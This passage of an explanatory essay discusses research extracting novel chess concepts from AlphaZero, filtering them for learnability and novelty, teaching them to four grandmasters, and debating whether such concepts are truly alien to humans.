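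Schut and colleagues then applied two filters. The first tested whether another network could learn the concept. The student network was an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's examples. They trained it on some of the examples and tested it on the rest. Students improved much more when trained on a concept's examples than on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of examples improved them as much as 10,000 to 250,000 steps of ordinary training.

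This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates. Schut and colleagues link that figure to their rule for choosing a student, so it isn't the share of concepts that students tried and failed to learn.

The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran human games and AlphaZero's games through AlphaZero's network and extracted the main patterns of activity from each. They kept a concept only if the patterns from AlphaZero's games always reconstructed it better than the same number of patterns from human games. This removed 27.1% of the remaining concepts, so about 17 of every 1,000 candidates passed both filters.

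A concept can pass the novelty filter without being new to people, because the filter compares games and a grandmaster might know an idea that rarely comes up in human play.

### Teaching four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each worked on three or four concepts. They first solved one set of puzzles without help, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's preferred lines, and finally tried a new set based on the same concepts. Each set had four puzzles for nearly every concept. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

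| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster chose to develop White's bishop to a good central square. AlphaZero first moves the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, which provokes Black into advancing a pawn in front of the king, and then drops it back to the grandmaster's square. A few moves later, White gives up the queen for a knight and a bishop, nominally nine points for six. White stands better because the pawn's advance has weakened Black's king, and would be losing if the pawn hadn't moved.

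The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of its four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. Commenting on another puzzle for the same concept, the grandmaster called one of White's moves useful but another part of the plan "not natural".

Across all 13 concepts, scores rose on eight, stayed the same on three and fell on two. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept, with a standard error (the typical size of chance error in an average) of 0.12. That standard error seems too small, because eight gains, three ties and two losses with this average imply at least 0.3 if each concept counts once. The result is encouraging but could be luck, since if the lessons had no effect and gains and losses were equally likely, eight or more gains out of ten changes would still happen about 5% of the time.

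The grandmasters may also have learned something more general, such as to look for strange moves when a puzzle comes from AlphaZero. Schut and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think players at this level already look for such moves. A control group that studied random positions from AlphaZero's games would have helped settle the question. The student networks had such a comparison, and it showed that studying a concept's examples also improved their play in unrelated positions. Some of the grandmasters' gains could also have come from general improvement.

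*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) suggests a more direct test, in which a person sees new positions and predicts whether the machine's concept is present in each. This would show whether the person applies the concept to the same positions as the machine does. Finding the best move doesn't show this, because a person can find it for a different reason.

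### New concepts or new combinations?

*We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* (2025) describes the concepts in this experiment as "alien, but learnable". If that's right, they fit the idea that minds draw on a shared set of concepts, and that human players had found only some of them.

But the concepts may be less alien than this suggests. Provoking a weakness and sacrificing a queen are both familiar ideas, and Schut and colleagues say the combination surprised the players. They suspect that people and AlphaZero differ partly in which concepts they treat as relevant to a position. For instance, AlphaZero puts less emphasis on material and switches more readily between sides of the board. A player who learns to do the same weighs familiar concepts differently, but may not have gained a new one.

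The study also can't show that people could learn everything AlphaZero knows. Its method finds only concepts that a weighted sum can express, and the first filter keeps only those that a student network, an earlier AlphaZero with the same design, can learn from examples. A concept that people could never learn would be the strongest evidence against shared abstractions, but the method might well miss it or the filter remove it. Even a concept that the student learned might be too hard for a human brain. The three concepts with no gain and the two with a loss could be examples, but four puzzles per concept are too few to tell.

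Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, studied a different chess network, a 270-million-weight transformer that plays at grandmaster level. Its early layers encoded human concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in deeper layers. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the deeper layers drift towards alien representations. The network may instead use the human concepts early and then discard whatever it no longer needs to choose a move. McGrath and colleagues similarly found that many concepts became no easier to read after the halfway point of AlphaZero's network, and that some became harder.

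In 2016, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo surprised experts with a very unusual 37th move in a game it won against the champion Lee Sedol. *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary* says that people still don't understand the general concept behind the move. But *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that ideas from game-playing systems have changed how experts approach these games, so people can evidently learn some of them without a special course. The version of AlphaGo that played Lee began by learning from human games, which makes it a less clean test than AlphaZero.

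AlphaZero isn't fully independent of people either. People invented chess, and the network receives each position already divided into squares and pieces. It never has to discover what counts as an object, as an alien or an AI that had to make sense of raw light and sound would. McGrath and colleagues also tested it on positions from human games, where human concepts are most likely to be useful. Its piece values are good evidence that very different players can converge once they share a game and a way of describing the board.
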